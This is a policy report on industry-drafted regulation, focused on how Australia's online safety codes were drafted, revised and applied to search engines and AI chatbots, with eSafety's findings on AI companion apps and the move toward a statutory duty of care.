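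Ayres and Braithwaite intended tripartism mainly for applying existing rules. They thought extending it to writing rules might have merit, but that a single group would then be too narrow a basis for public participation. They also took seriously the risk that activists would prefer confrontation to results. Scholz's study of 34 American states found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers filed more complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that poor enforcement might cause the complaints, and argued that groups act more moderately when they have real power and good information.

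*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critical reply to the book, objects that the book underrates the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, so its remedies would probably not make regulation serve the general welfare any better. The objection has force because a group included in the regulatory process is another body that a company can try to influence, but it does not show that regulators do better alone. On his web page *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite still maintains that without a third party, "money power" will capture and corrupt regulation.

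### Self-regulation with and without a threat

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models industry bodies that police their own members, like the American stock exchanges and securities dealers' association. In the model, the body chooses how often to investigate members for cheating customers, and how heavily to punish them, to maximise its members' welfare. It investigates less often than customers would want. If the government can also investigate, the body investigates more, but only enough to keep the government from stepping in.

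This matches the bargaining example, in which industry offers the weakest draft that the regulator will accept. The model concerns enforcing rules, not drafting them, and it is theoretical, with no measurements of real exchanges. It still suggests that a regulator should not treat an industry's increased effort as evidence that the industry now shares the regulator's goals. That effort should decline if the threat of intervention fades.

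The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can happen when the threat is weak. The American industry association launched it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to commit to environmental and safety principles, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed several thousand American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release figures that facilities had to report to the government. After taking account of the toxicity of different chemicals, they found that members were improving more slowly than non-members.

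Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed in other ways. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to account for this by comparing statistically similar plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, while pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year. One possible explanation is that membership improved companies' reputations without requiring them to do anything to deserve it.

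Both studies count against the idea that companies will keep to good rules simply because their industry wrote them. Braithwaite expected writing the rules to increase commitment to them, but he also wanted inspections and criminal penalties. Neither study tests industry drafting with public approval, because the Responsible Care principles didn't need a regulator's approval and no court could enforce them.

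### Applying the theory to AI

AI policy experts have raised several of the same concerns. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. The interviews record what experts worry about but do not measure how far companies have changed any rule.

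The following applications are inferences from the theory. Industry drafting gives companies formal control of the agenda, so the regulator's fallback of writing its own rule matters a great deal. A regulator with few people who can test frontier AI models would find this expensive and hard to do well, which would allow developers to propose a weaker code. It would also struggle to tell an effective safeguard from one that only looks effective, especially if the developer held most of the test results. Independent access to the models would therefore improve the regulator's bargaining position as well as its knowledge.

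Developers' expertise should be most useful where their interests are close to the public's. A company has its own reasons to prevent theft of its models, so a draft code on security could reflect a real effort to find out what works. It has less reason to propose costly limits on a companion chatbot whose users talk to it for hours. A regulator could reasonably let industry lead on security while setting firm minimum requirements for companion chatbots.

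Stigler's theory suggests that the regulator should watch for rules that keep out competitors. If a code required tests that only the largest developers could afford, a smaller company might have to leave the market even if its model posed little danger. The regulator would need to ask whether cheaper tests could provide the same protection, and could not rely on the drafters to suggest them.

A third party would need funding and access to information that did not depend on the developers. Academics and non-profit groups are candidates, but the experts' concern about academics suggests that some of them may already be too close to the companies. A regulator should therefore be wary of letting any one group speak for the public.

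Braithwaite's original proposal may suit frontier AI better than an industry-wide code does. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a regulator could review each company's rules separately and update them without waiting for the others to agree. His rule on internal inspectors could apply to a developer's safety team. The team's reports would stay confidential as long as management followed its advice, so that staff could write frankly, but the team's head would have to tell the regulator if management overruled it. A common code would make more sense for the thousands of businesses that build products on these models, because reviewing each business's rules separately would be much less practical.

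## What happened when internet companies drafted Australia's online safety codes?

Australian industry associations have written two sets of online safety codes. The first set, from 2022 and 2023, deals with illegal material such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. The second, from 2024 and 2025, is meant to keep children away from pornography, self-harm material and other content unsuitable for them. The associations submitted 17 codes, of which eSafety registered 15 and refused two. It accepted none of the eight drafts in the first round as first submitted.

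### The first round

In September 2021, seven months before it formally asked for codes, eSafety published a paper with 11 policy positions on what the codes should contain and how industry should develop them. According to eSafety's submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), the regulator and industry agreed to deal with the most harmful material first.

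Six associations drafted the codes, including Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), whose members include Google and Microsoft, and the Communications Alliance, a telecommunications body. By early September 2022 they had published eight draft codes and a document of common terms, and the public had until 2 October to comment (iTnews, *Online industry safety code drafts go public*). On 18 November they submitted the drafts to eSafety, with a log of the public's comments and the associations' replies.

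Julie Inman Grant, the Commissioner, responded on 9 February 2023 with a separate letter on each draft, titled *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023). She told the associations that she intended to write a standard in place of any code she did not register. Among other things, she objected to the definition of an "Australian end-user" in the common terms as someone who ordinarily lives in Australia. The Act covers anyone using a service in Australia, so the drafts would have left out a child visiting the country. The associations kept the phrase but changed its definition to match the Act.

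They resubmitted all eight codes on 31 March. On 31 May eSafety decided to register five, refuse two and postpone its decision on the search engine code. The five covered social media, app stores, hosting, internet access and equipment.

One of the refused codes covered "designated internet services", which include most websites as well as online file and photo storage. The associations had agreed that the riskiest websites should look for known child abuse images, but would not extend this duty to storage services such as iCloud and Google Drive. They cited "privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". In its *Summary of Reasons* (2023), eSafety replied that companies could detect known images without looking through people's files. A specialist organisation verifies that an image shows abuse and gives it a digital fingerprint, called a hash. The storage service compares the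 hashes of its users' files with the hashes of verified images. Many services, including some large storage providers, already did this.

That answer works only for images that someone has already verified. eSafety accepted that tools for finding new abuse images had often not been tested and used at scale, so it wanted companies to commit to investing in better ones. It also found a loophole in the draft, which required storage services to have policies against illegal material but didn't require a service to enforce them if it considered itself unable to review users' files. eSafety pointed out that such a service could still make enquiries or send warnings, and could change its design over time.

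The other refused code covered messaging, email, dating and online games. It did not require email providers or some partially encrypted messaging services to detect known abuse material, according to eSafety's announcement of the decisions. Inman Grant called this requirement and others missing from the code "non-negotiable".

eSafety then had to write the rules itself. It opened public consultation on its draft standards in November 2023, registered the final versions on 21 June 2024 and brought them into force on 22 December. It also gave companies a grace period on enforcement until June 2025. Refusing the two codes therefore left storage and messaging without binding rules for a year longer than social media. eSafety accepted that delay rather than a weaker draft.

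### The part generative AI played

eSafety postponed its decision on the search engine code because of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. This had not been one of its original complaints. Inman Grant's February letter on the search draft criticised a vague promise of investment and slow reporting to the regulator, and did not mention AI. Microsoft and Google had announced earlier that week that they would build generative AI into their search engines, but the draft resubmitted in March did not deal with the change either.

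The Act's definition of illegal material already included synthetic images, so the gap was in the draft's description of a search engine. A conventional search engine points people to material on other sites, while one with generative AI can also write an answer or create an image. In *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections* (2023), Inman Grant said the draft was "clearly no longer fit for purpose".

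eSafety asked for a new version within four weeks. The associations delivered one on 6 July and, after more comments from eSafety, another on 14 August. The code entered the register on 12 September 2023, 104 days after eSafety had postponed its decision. It covers AI features that are part of a search engine, but leaves separate AI applications to other codes and standards.

That was quick by the standards of this process, but the code still took another six months to come into force, in March 2024. It then required search companies to review the risks of features they had added since 9 March 2023, so some features could have been in use for a year before the review was compulsory.

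### The second round

On 1 July 2024 eSafety asked the associations for codes that would prevent children from seeing pornography and other high-impact material, and give all users better tools to avoid it. The associations sent preliminary drafts, received eSafety's comments, and held a public consultation and roundtables in October and November. After an extension, five associations submitted the codes on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. BSA, a software industry group that had helped draft the first set, was not among them.

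In April eSafety told the associations which drafts it thought it could register and asked for further commitments, particularly on AI chatbots. The associations submitted a revised search code on 20 May, and eSafety registered the codes for search, hosting and internet access on 27 June. In July the associations submitted new versions of the codes still under assessment. eSafety registered the other six codes, including those with duties for companion chatbots, on 9 September, and they came into force on 9 March 2026. There were nine codes this time because social media had one for its core features and another for messaging.

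eSafety later told the Senate committee that industry's initial drafts had left out the dangers of AI in search and of AI companions, and that industry addressed them only after the Commissioner raised concerns. This is a serious weakness in the case for industry drafting, because companies should be the first to know what their new products can do. Google and Microsoft presumably knew about their plans for AI search before they announced them.

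eSafety was slow to raise the subject too. Its February 2023 letter on search did not mention AI, and none of the example measures it later cited from its July 2024 position paper concerned chatbots. In both rounds, eSafety caught the problem late, while deciding whether to approve the codes. Without that stage, the drafts would have become law with the gaps still in them.

### How long the codes took

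The dates in eSafety's register and its Senate submission make it possible to calculate how long each group of rules took, from the formal request to the day they came into force:

| Rules | Request | Registered | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five codes on illegal material | 11 April 2022 | 16 June 2023 | 16 December 2023 | 614 days (20 months) |
| Search code on illegal material | 11 April 2022 | 12 September 2023 | 12 March 2024 | 701 days (23 months) |
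| Two standards written by eSafety | 11 April 2022 | 21 June 2024 | 22 December 2024 | 986 days (32 months) |
| Three codes protecting children | 1 July 2024 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 544 days (18 months) |
| Six codes protecting children | 1 July 2024 | 9 September 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 616 days (20 months) |

The process did not get much faster with practice. The last six codes eSafety registered took two days longer than the first five. Some of their most important measures came even later. For example, app stores had until 9 September 2026, more than two years after eSafety's request, to start checking people's ages before letting them download adult apps.

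About six months of each total is the wait between registration and commencement. In the first codes, the associations set this delay in the common terms they wrote. It gave companies time to prepare but also postponed scrutiny. Under the original search draft, eSafety could not have received a compliance report until at least 18 months after registration.

The two standards took longest because eSafety had to wait for industry's attempt to fail before writing its own rules. After refusing the codes, eSafety took 387 days to consult on the standards and register them. Industry's codes took between 361 and 519 days from request to registration. eSafety had some advantage, since it could build on the rejected drafts and a year of argument about them. Even so, these figures are little evidence that industry can produce rules faster than a regulator.

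### What changed between draft and final code

eSafety published its February 2023 objections, so we can compare some of the draft provisions with the versions it registered:

| Subject | Draft of November 2022 | Registered code |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting known terrorist material on social media | Only "very large" services had to do it | All services in the highest risk group must do it |
| Investing in tools to find child abuse material on social media | Covered only known images | Also covers new images |
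| Improving search engines | Companies had to invest in their algorithms, test them and publish information about how they index pages | Companies must also adjust the algorithms where appropriate after testing, and take steps to keep illegal material out of results |

The original social media draft would have required less than some of the industry's largest companies had already promised. As Inman Grant reminded the associations, Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube had since 2020 endorsed voluntary principles that included fighting new child abuse material. An industry-wide code also has to suit companies that had not made that promise, which may explain why the drafters set a lower standard. Their first draft was therefore a poor guide to what the leading companies considered feasible.

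eSafety had enough technical knowledge to challenge the draft. Inman Grant pointed out that more than 200 organisations used PhotoDNA, a tool for matching images, and that smaller companies could get alerts about terrorist material from an outside group. The associations then gave way on social media but not on storage. The threat of a standard probably helped, although we can't separate its effect from that of her arguments.

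On search, the original draft would have let a company test its algorithms, find a problem and do nothing. Inman Grant asked for a clearer commitment but did not say which techniques companies should use. The *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2023) names several:

- tuning, or adjusting a model's behaviour;
- classifiers, which sort material into categories such as safe and illegal;
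- adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system produce bad results;
- meta prompts, which are standing instructions to an AI model.

The code also reflects knowledge of how the search business works. Some search engines show another company's results under their own brand, so the code places the duties on whichever company controls the underlying technology. A search engine that removes a link to an illegal page must also stop linking to its own stored copy, where people could still find the material.

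Some of this detail probably came from the companies, although eSafety commented on two versions and may have suggested part of it. It is harder to tell how much the detail achieves, because companies must take "appropriate steps" and the four techniques are only examples of what they might do. The social media draft had used the same phrase for how services should respond to complaints, and Inman Grant had criticised it because a company could take ineffective steps and claim to have complied.

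eSafety also settled for less than it wanted on risk assessment. In February it had worried that social media companies would underestimate their own risk and so avoid the strictest duties. Under the registered code, companies still assess themselves, but a service that falls between two risk levels must apply the higher one. eSafety's reasons for registering the code acknowledge "some uncertainty" in this arrangement but conclude that the flexibility is appropriate for such a varied group of services.

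Both sides described the codes as spreading existing good practice. DIGI said the search code involved "codifying best practices for industry" (Lincoln Daily News), and eSafety said the second set of codes adopted measures that major platforms already used. Google, for example, already turned on its SafeSearch filter when its systems indicated that a user might be under 18. Extending such measures to every company is useful because those that lag behind may expose children to the most harm, but it does less to improve the leading companies.

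### Did the drafts favour large companies?

Nottingham (2022), in *A Safer, More Centralised Australian Internet*, argued that the associations had written the first drafts as if only businesses ran websites. The draft for designated internet services excused "general purpose" sites from risk assessments, but defined them with a closed list that included commerce, health, news and education. Nottingham's personal website did not clearly fit the list, so a strict reading would have required him to assess its risks and set up a trust and safety function. He also asked whether volunteers who develop the Linux operating system would have to attend the industry's annual safety forum.

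For social media services, the lowest risk level excluded any service with chat, image sharing or user profiles. Nottingham expected the cost of compliance to push community forums onto Facebook, which would earn money from their members. He thought this unsurprising given that groups of large internet companies organised the drafting, though he did not accuse the associations of intending it. He wanted eSafety to reject the codes and make the drafters consult more widely.

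eSafety's answer was that the heaviest duties fell on the largest services. In its reasons for registering the social media code, it said that Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and TikTok should have more obligations than small community sites. Only services at the highest risk level, which would generally have more than three million Australian users, had to search for known abuse and terrorist material. That is a good answer on the most expensive duties, but it leaves part of Nottingham's complaint standing. A small forum that let its members create public profiles still did not meet the criteria for the lowest level.

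The designated internet services code never took effect because eSafety refused it for being too weak on storage, not because it burdened small sites. By then the list of general purpose sites included counselling services and web browsers, but eSafety's summary of the list still did not mention personal websites. This fits the concern that a regulator looking for weak rules may overlook rules that are too strict for smaller competitors. The evidence for capture is limited because Nottingham predicted the effects of a draft and did not measure what happened to community sites.

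### Did industry drafting weaken protections?

Reset.Tech Australia's *A duty of care in Australia's Online Safety Act* (2024) argues the opposite, that the codes asked too little of companies. The group, which campaigns for stronger technology regulation, said industry-drafted codes appeared to have "actively reduced minimum protections" set out in the legislation. The briefing refers readers to the group's earlier work for the evidence.

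eSafety maintains that the codes "lift the bar for the entire online industry". The two claims use different baselines. The registered codes gave eSafety duties it could enforce, while the Act's general safety expectations, the subject of Reset.Tech's criticism, let it ask companies what they were doing but not compel them to take particular steps. A code could therefore improve on what eSafety could enforce and still fall short of what those expectations described. The comparison of drafts supports Reset.Tech's suspicion about what industry would offer if nobody could refuse it, but eSafety's objections removed some of the weakest provisions before registration.

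Similar criticism came up in the Senate inquiry into the second search code, as recorded in the committee's *Issues regarding the implementation of age assurance measures*. Rys Farthing, an expert on children's rights policy, told the committee that letting industry draft the codes does not necessarily produce the strongest safety or privacy protections. The Alannah & Madeline Foundation, a children's charity, wanted services to apply their safest settings to everyone and check ages only when someone sought adult material. It thought companies were unlikely to put safety and privacy first in this way unless a publicly accountable regulator wrote the code.

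Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology warned the committee of regulatory capture and said that industry self-regulation had "repeatedly failed". That description does not quite fit, because the regulator had refused two codes and forced changes to others. Their proposal to involve academics, child welfare experts and community groups in oversight is still relevant. In both rounds such groups could comment on the drafts, and in the second they could attend roundtables, but the associations decided what to do with their advice.

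DIGI, which led work on the search code, replied that the Commissioner could enforce the codes and demand information from companies. Platforms also had to report on their measures and explain why they were appropriate, taking into account free speech, privacy and children's rights. These are real checks on how companies follow a code, but they do not address Farthing's objection to letting companies write it.

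### Democratic scrutiny

The Senate ordered its inquiry on 27 August 2025, two months after eSafety registered the search code. The committee received 101 submissions, as well as about 3,400 letters from what appeared to be an organised campaign, according to its report's *Introduction*. Many submissions raised concerns about age checks. Some groups feared that companies would collect more personal data, and others feared that automated filters would block sexual health information along with pornography.

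Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, argued that eSafety and industry should not be the only judges of whether the codes succeeded. It wanted the Australian Human Rights Commission and the privacy regulator to oversee them too. eSafety told the committee that the associations had met the legal requirements for public consultation, and that codes "are not legislation". It also confirmed that the tribunal could not review its decision to register a code. This was legally accurate, but it largely conceded the critics' point, since millions of people would use search engines under rules that no elected body had approved.

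The committee reported in late November, a month before the code was due to take effect. In *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, it said many concerns about age checks remained unresolved and it still did not know which methods search companies would use. It recommended a statutory digital duty of care but proposed no changes to the search code, which Parliament had no power to strike down.

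## What do the Australian codes require of AI services, and have companies complied?

A company that offers an AI chatbot in Australia has to follow eSafety's 2024 standard for websites and apps, which deals with illegal material, and the industry's codes to protect children, which took effect on 9 March 2026. Both apply to the same technology, and often to the same service, so we can compare what the regulator and the industry each asked of AI companies.

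### Which AI services the codes cover

Most chatbots with their own website or app come under the industry's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025). Its main AI rules apply to any service that lets people generate material with a machine learning model and could produce at least one of five types. A document of common terms, the *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), defines these types, which are roughly:

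- online pornography;
- other "high-impact" descriptions of sexual activity, which can include explicit chat;
- material that encourages or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders;
- shocking or gratuitous images of real or realistic violence;
- material that encourages or gives instructions for killing or seriously injuring someone.

These rules do not apply to a service whose controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial". The codes do not define that word, but eSafety interprets it strictly in its *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025). It considers the consequences of generating the material almost always significant, so the risk is immaterial only if the service is very unlikely to produce it. For a general-purpose chatbot, eSafety expects companies to check training data, users' prompts and the model's outputs. Such guidance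 gives eSafety some influence over what the industry's wording means in practice, though a court could still interpret it differently.

Chatbots built into social networks, messaging apps and games come under other codes, which have separate rules for companion chatbots. eSafety asked for these rules in June 2025, according to its *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025). Under the *Schedule 5 Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which covers messaging and games, a company leaves the chatbot out when it rates the risk of the rest of the service. A risky chatbot therefore cannot benefit from the low risk rating of an otherwise safe app.

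The common terms distinguish companions from assistants that complete tasks or answer factual questions, so an ordinary assistant inside a social network does not seem to count as a companion. But eSafety's guidance suggests that social networks with built-in generative AI must follow the companion rules.

A company that supplies models for other businesses to build into their products has much lighter duties. The code and eSafety's standard both automatically treat such a service as low risk. The provider of the app that uses the model has the main duties, even though the code states that this provider may not have "sufficient visibility and control" of the model. In that case, the provider has to rely on whatever other safeguards it can add. This is a poor fit for frontier AI, because the model's developer is usually best able to change how it behaves.

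### What each risk rating requires

The provider of a stand-alone AI service rates the risk that Australian children will use it to generate each of the five types of material. The rating is high, moderate or low, and the code gives no numerical thresholds. The provider must write down its method, use people with relevant expertise and consider factors such as how many children use the service and what safeguards it has. A service whose main purpose is to generate one of the five types is automatically high risk for that type. eSafety can ask for the rating and the reasons for it, and can dispute a rating that doesn't fit the code's criteria.

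If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages and keep children away from the service or the material in question, where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. It can use photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks or a parent's confirmation, among other methods. Asking users to state their age is not enough on its own, and neither is a ban on children in the terms of use. The provider must also test whether its age checks work, but the code sets no accuracy target. Under the common terms, the checks may still be appropriate even if some users get round them.

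If the risk is moderate, the provider can check ages, or it can block the material, regularly test its models for the risk of producing it, and promptly make changes after those tests.

A service with a low rating for all five types has none of the specific duties in the code's table for generative AI. Those duties include testing models and sending compliance reports to eSafety. A company that wrongly rates itself low therefore does not have to run the tests that might reveal its mistake.

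A general-purpose chatbot with strong safeguards could avoid the AI category, though its provider would still have to assess the risk of exposing children to pornography and self-harm material. With somewhat weaker safeguards, the chatbot might be moderate risk, and its provider could choose blocking and testing over age checks. Most general-purpose chatbots can therefore stay open to children and let adults use them without proving their age, as long as the safeguards work.

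Websites where people upload and download AI models, such as Hugging Face, must tell customers to obey Australian content laws, take proportionate action against those who do not, and give people a way to report breaches. The code's guidance suggests a platform's existing contract terms may already be enough. These websites do not need a risk assessment or age checks. If someone downloads a model and generates pornography at home, the code does not treat the result as part of the platform's service.

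Other clauses in the common terms give companies more flexibility. A company may decide, after weighing the relevant considerations, that the appropriate response to a requirement is to take "no steps". The presence of harmful material does not by itself prove a breach. Companies had until 9 September 2026 to complete their first risk assessments. Until then, a company with reasonable grounds for being late was not in breach if it satisfied eSafety that it was working towards compliance.

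### How the rules apply to one companion chatbot

Take an invented app that offers a virtual romantic partner. It is free, users join by ticking a box to say they are adults, and the chatbot will write explicit messages and create pornographic pictures on request. The company sells it mainly as a source of companionship, so it has to assess the risk of sexual material and does not automatically get a high rating. It might reach these conclusions:

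| Type of material | Risk of children generating it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit chat | High, because children can easily join and the chatbot complies | Check ages before allowing it |
| Pornographic images | High, for the same reason | Check ages before allowing them |
| Self-harm material | Moderate, because a filter catches most requests | Check ages, or block the material and test the model |
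| Violent images | Low, because the app reliably refuses | Nothing specific |
| Instructions for violence | Low, because the app reliably refuses | Nothing specific |

The tick box would no longer be enough. The company could check everyone's age when they join, which would also meet its main duty on self-harm. It could instead let children use a version without sexual content and check ages only for the explicit version, but then it would have to block self-harm material and test the model for it. Or it could remove the sexual content for everyone. If that lowered the risk to moderate, the company would not need age checks.

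While any of its ratings is high, the company must also consult safety groups or academics, refer unresolved complaints about breaches of the code to eSafety, and consider extra safeguards before making a change that would significantly increase the risk. It must have a section of the service with details of counselling organisations. This code does not require the chatbot to offer help when a user mentions suicide, whereas search engines must give crisis information to people who look for self-harm material.

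The chatbot could also encourage a child to depend on it emotionally without breaching these duties, as long as it avoided the five types of material. The lower house later added this danger to the bill for the new statutory duty, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

Age checks would not satisfy eSafety's own standard. If the chatbot played a child in sexual conversations, the company would have to prevent this for adult users too, because the standard covers written descriptions as well as images.

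### How eSafety's own rules differ

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) defines its main category of AI services in almost the same way, including the exception for an "immaterial" risk. But it does not let a company in that category reduce its duties further by rating itself moderate or low. The main differences for those services are:

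| | Industry code | eSafety's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmful outputs | Optional if the service checks ages | Compulsory for child sexual exploitation and terrorist material |
| Testing and adjusting models | Optional if the service checks ages | Compulsory for the same material |
| Checking training data | No specific duty | Compulsory for child sexual abuse material |
| Distinguishing AI-generated material | No specific duty | Compulsory |
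| Investing in better safeguards | No specific duty for generated material | Compulsory each year for services with at least a million monthly Australian users |
| Telling eSafety about a risky new feature | Can wait for an annual report | As soon as practicable after deciding to add it |
| Reporting on compliance | Steps taken, reasons and risk assessment | Also how much illegal material the company found, how it found it and what it could not detect |

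Some of these differences arise because the law treats the kinds of material differently. Adults may lawfully view most pornography, so it makes sense to restrict only children's access. An age check would not address child sexual abuse material, which is illegal for anyone to generate.

That does not explain the weaker rules on reporting. A regulator needs early warning of a new feature that might show children pornography, just as it does for one that might generate illegal images. eSafety had good reason to want advance notice, because it had found AI features missing from the industry's drafts. eSafety's own standard partly makes up for the weaker rule by also requiring notice of features likely to generate the most explicit pornography.

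The standard and the industry code differ similarly on model-sharing websites. Under the standard, a platform's terms must require anyone who uploads a model to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it will generate child sexual exploitation or terrorist material. If the platform learns that people are using a model to generate such material, it must act, for example by limiting access to the model. The industry code covers only customers' conduct, not how they built their models.

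The wording of the two documents also suggests that industry did not supply the technical knowledge. The code's provisions on blocking, testing and adjusting models repeat the standard almost word for word, and eSafety had made the standard before the associations published their drafts. Companies could comment on eSafety's draft, so some of the ideas may have come from them. But the code adds no detail about how or how often to test a model, or what failure rate is acceptable. It also makes one small change in the companies' favour. The standard requires "systems, processes and technologies" to block harmful outputs, while the code requires "systems, processes and/or technologies", which could allow a company to comply without a technical safeguard.

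The industry's code is more precise in other places. It separates five types of material, so a service that is dangerous for one type does not face the same duties for all the others. It also lists acceptable age checks and rules out the weakest ones. We can't credit industry with all of this, because eSafety had published its views on age checks before the associations wrote their drafts.

Both documents set requirements for a model based on the material it produces. Their provisions on instructions for violence and terrorism come closest to the concerns of frontier AI safety. Neither document covers whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, resist human control or help to build a more capable successor, so comparing them cannot show which method would handle those dangers better.

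### What four companion apps told eSafety

On 16 October 2025, five months before the code for AI services took effect, eSafety sent notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. As *eSafety requires providers of AI companion chatbots to explain* describes, it used its power to ask about the government's general safety expectations rather than its powers under the codes. Companies that do not answer can face penalties.

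eSafety published the results in March 2026 as *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The answers cover July to September 2025, and the last row of this table gives the changes that companies had made or promised by March:

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
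| Dedicated safety staff or moderators | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Later change | Added age checks and removed chat for under-18s | Began charging for chat | Promised further age checks | Left Australia |

These answers cannot show whether the companies complied with the industry code, which was not yet in force. They are relevant to eSafety's standard, which had applied since December 2024 and, as eSafety points out, requires AI companion providers to report child sexual exploitation material. Neither Chai nor Nomi told eSafety that it reported such material to the police or to the American organisation that collects these reports. Neither warned users who asked for new abuse material that accessing it could be a crime, although the standard requires a prominent warning for people looking for abuse images. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child sexual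 exploitation material, and eSafety considered this inadequate.

Nine months after a standard written by the regulator took effect, some small companies therefore still lacked basic precautions. The notices contained no direct questions about the standard, so the companies' answers do not establish a breach. But the answers suggest that who writes the rules matters less if companies do not expect anyone to check compliance.

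The companies also said how many user reports they had confirmed as breaches of their own terms. In three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and 642 about self-harm. Nomi confirmed none about pornography and two about each of the others. Nomi's lower counts do not show that it is safer, because Character.AI had many more young Australian users. A company with fewer rules or moderators may also record fewer breaches. Chub AI's terms, for example, did not mention pornography.

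eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 helps to show how much of the problem these apps represent. Eight per cent had used an AI companion, and 5 per cent had used Character.AI. But 79 per cent had used either a companion or an ordinary AI assistant, and 54 per cent of those had used one for purposes such as discussing their feelings or getting advice about their health. That is about 43 per cent of all the children surveyed, or five times the share who had used a companion app. Rules for general-purpose chatbots may therefore affect far more children than rules for companions, even though companions are more likely to produce sexual material.

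The changes at the four companies are encouraging, though some protect children more than others. Character.AI's removal of chat for children goes further than the code requires. Chai's decision to charge for chat may deter children, but a subscription does not necessarily show who is using the app. Chub AI left Australia, which reduced children's access to a service with few safeguards but also removed access for adults.

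In *eSafety report shows AI companions are putting children at risk*, the regulator links these changes to its notices. The approaching codes and pressure in other countries may also have contributed. No comparison group exists to separate these causes, because the codes applied to every companion app in Australia from the same day. eSafety chose four of the apps most popular with children, so their response may not be typical of smaller apps.

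### Why evidence under the codes is slow to arrive

The industry code delays evidence of whether companies are complying. No AI company has to submit its first report under the code before 9 March 2027, a year after the rules took effect and eighteen months after eSafety registered them. eSafety can investigate before then and ask how a company rated its risk, but only case by case. Under its own standard, eSafety has been able to demand compliance reports from AI companies since December 2025.

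Even when the reports arrive, companies will be describing their own safeguards. A company could accurately report that it had installed facial age estimation without showing how many children still got through. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, Inman Grant has argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work. She wants regulators to have the technical skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems directly.

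In October 2026, seven months after the codes came into force, the eSafety Commissioner's office was still calling for better safeguards to protect children from harmful AI content, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). On 25 November, Parliament passed the law that replaces the codes, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). That was more than three months before any AI company could be required to report under the codes.

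## Why is Australia replacing industry-drafted codes?

Australia moved away from industry drafting in two fields in 2026. In March the telecommunications regulator decided to write the main consumer rules for phone and internet companies itself. In November Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which replaces the online safety codes. Telecommunications companies will still have detailed rules to follow, while online services will have a broad duty to keep people safe and will have to work out more of the detail themselves.

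### The telecommunications code

The Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code sets rules on advertising, sales, contracts, billing and debt for household and small-business customers. The current version dates from 2019, and the industry's association, now called the Australian Telecommunications Alliance, began revising it in 2023. As with online safety codes, the regulator can register only a draft that provides appropriate community safeguards.

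In October 2025 the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), refused the new draft. ACMA called it "a marked improvement" on the 2019 code but found it too weak on responsible selling, credit assessments, disconnection and information about mobile coverage. Stricter rules in any of these areas could cost companies money. A salesperson who must check whether customers can afford a plan will probably sell fewer plans, and a company that publishes an accurate coverage map may lose customers to a rival with a better network. The draft fell short where companies' interests were furthest from their customers', as the theory of industry drafting predicts.

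ACMA gave the association 30 days to fix the existing code, the shortest period the law allows. Adam Suckling, ACMA's acting chair, said the industry had already had "extensive feedback and every opportunity to get this right". In March 2026 ACMA announced that it still had no code it could register and would write an industry standard instead, although ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, described the association's work as "extensive and constructive".

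Because ACMA refused the draft, the 2019 code stays in force until the new standard starts, and consumers have to wait for improvements that the industry had already offered. A regulator with no power to write its own rules would probably have accepted the draft, since it was better than the existing code. ACMA had that power, and evidently thought a stronger standard was worth the delay.

The law made the delay longer than necessary, because the Telecommunications Act 1997 requires ACMA to give industry a chance to write a code before ACMA can set a standard. By March 2026 the revision had been going on for more than two years, and ACMA still had to draft its standard and consult the public on it. eSafety's first two standards were slow for the same reason.

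ACMA had also been gradually shrinking the code by moving the rules on complaint handling, financial hardship and domestic violence into its own standards, and the March decision completed that change. O'Loughlin said that a standard would give ACMA "stronger and more immediately available enforcement powers". That would be a reason to replace the code with a standard even if the industry had written an excellent draft.

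Her other reasons included network outages, customers who could not reach the emergency number, and problems with the closure of the 3G mobile network. These events had little to do with the draft. They damaged confidence in the companies, but they do not show that an industry association writes worse consumer rules than a regulator. The better evidence is that the association knew ACMA's objections and knew ACMA could write a standard, but still did not produce a draft that ACMA would accept.

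### What the Rickard review recommended

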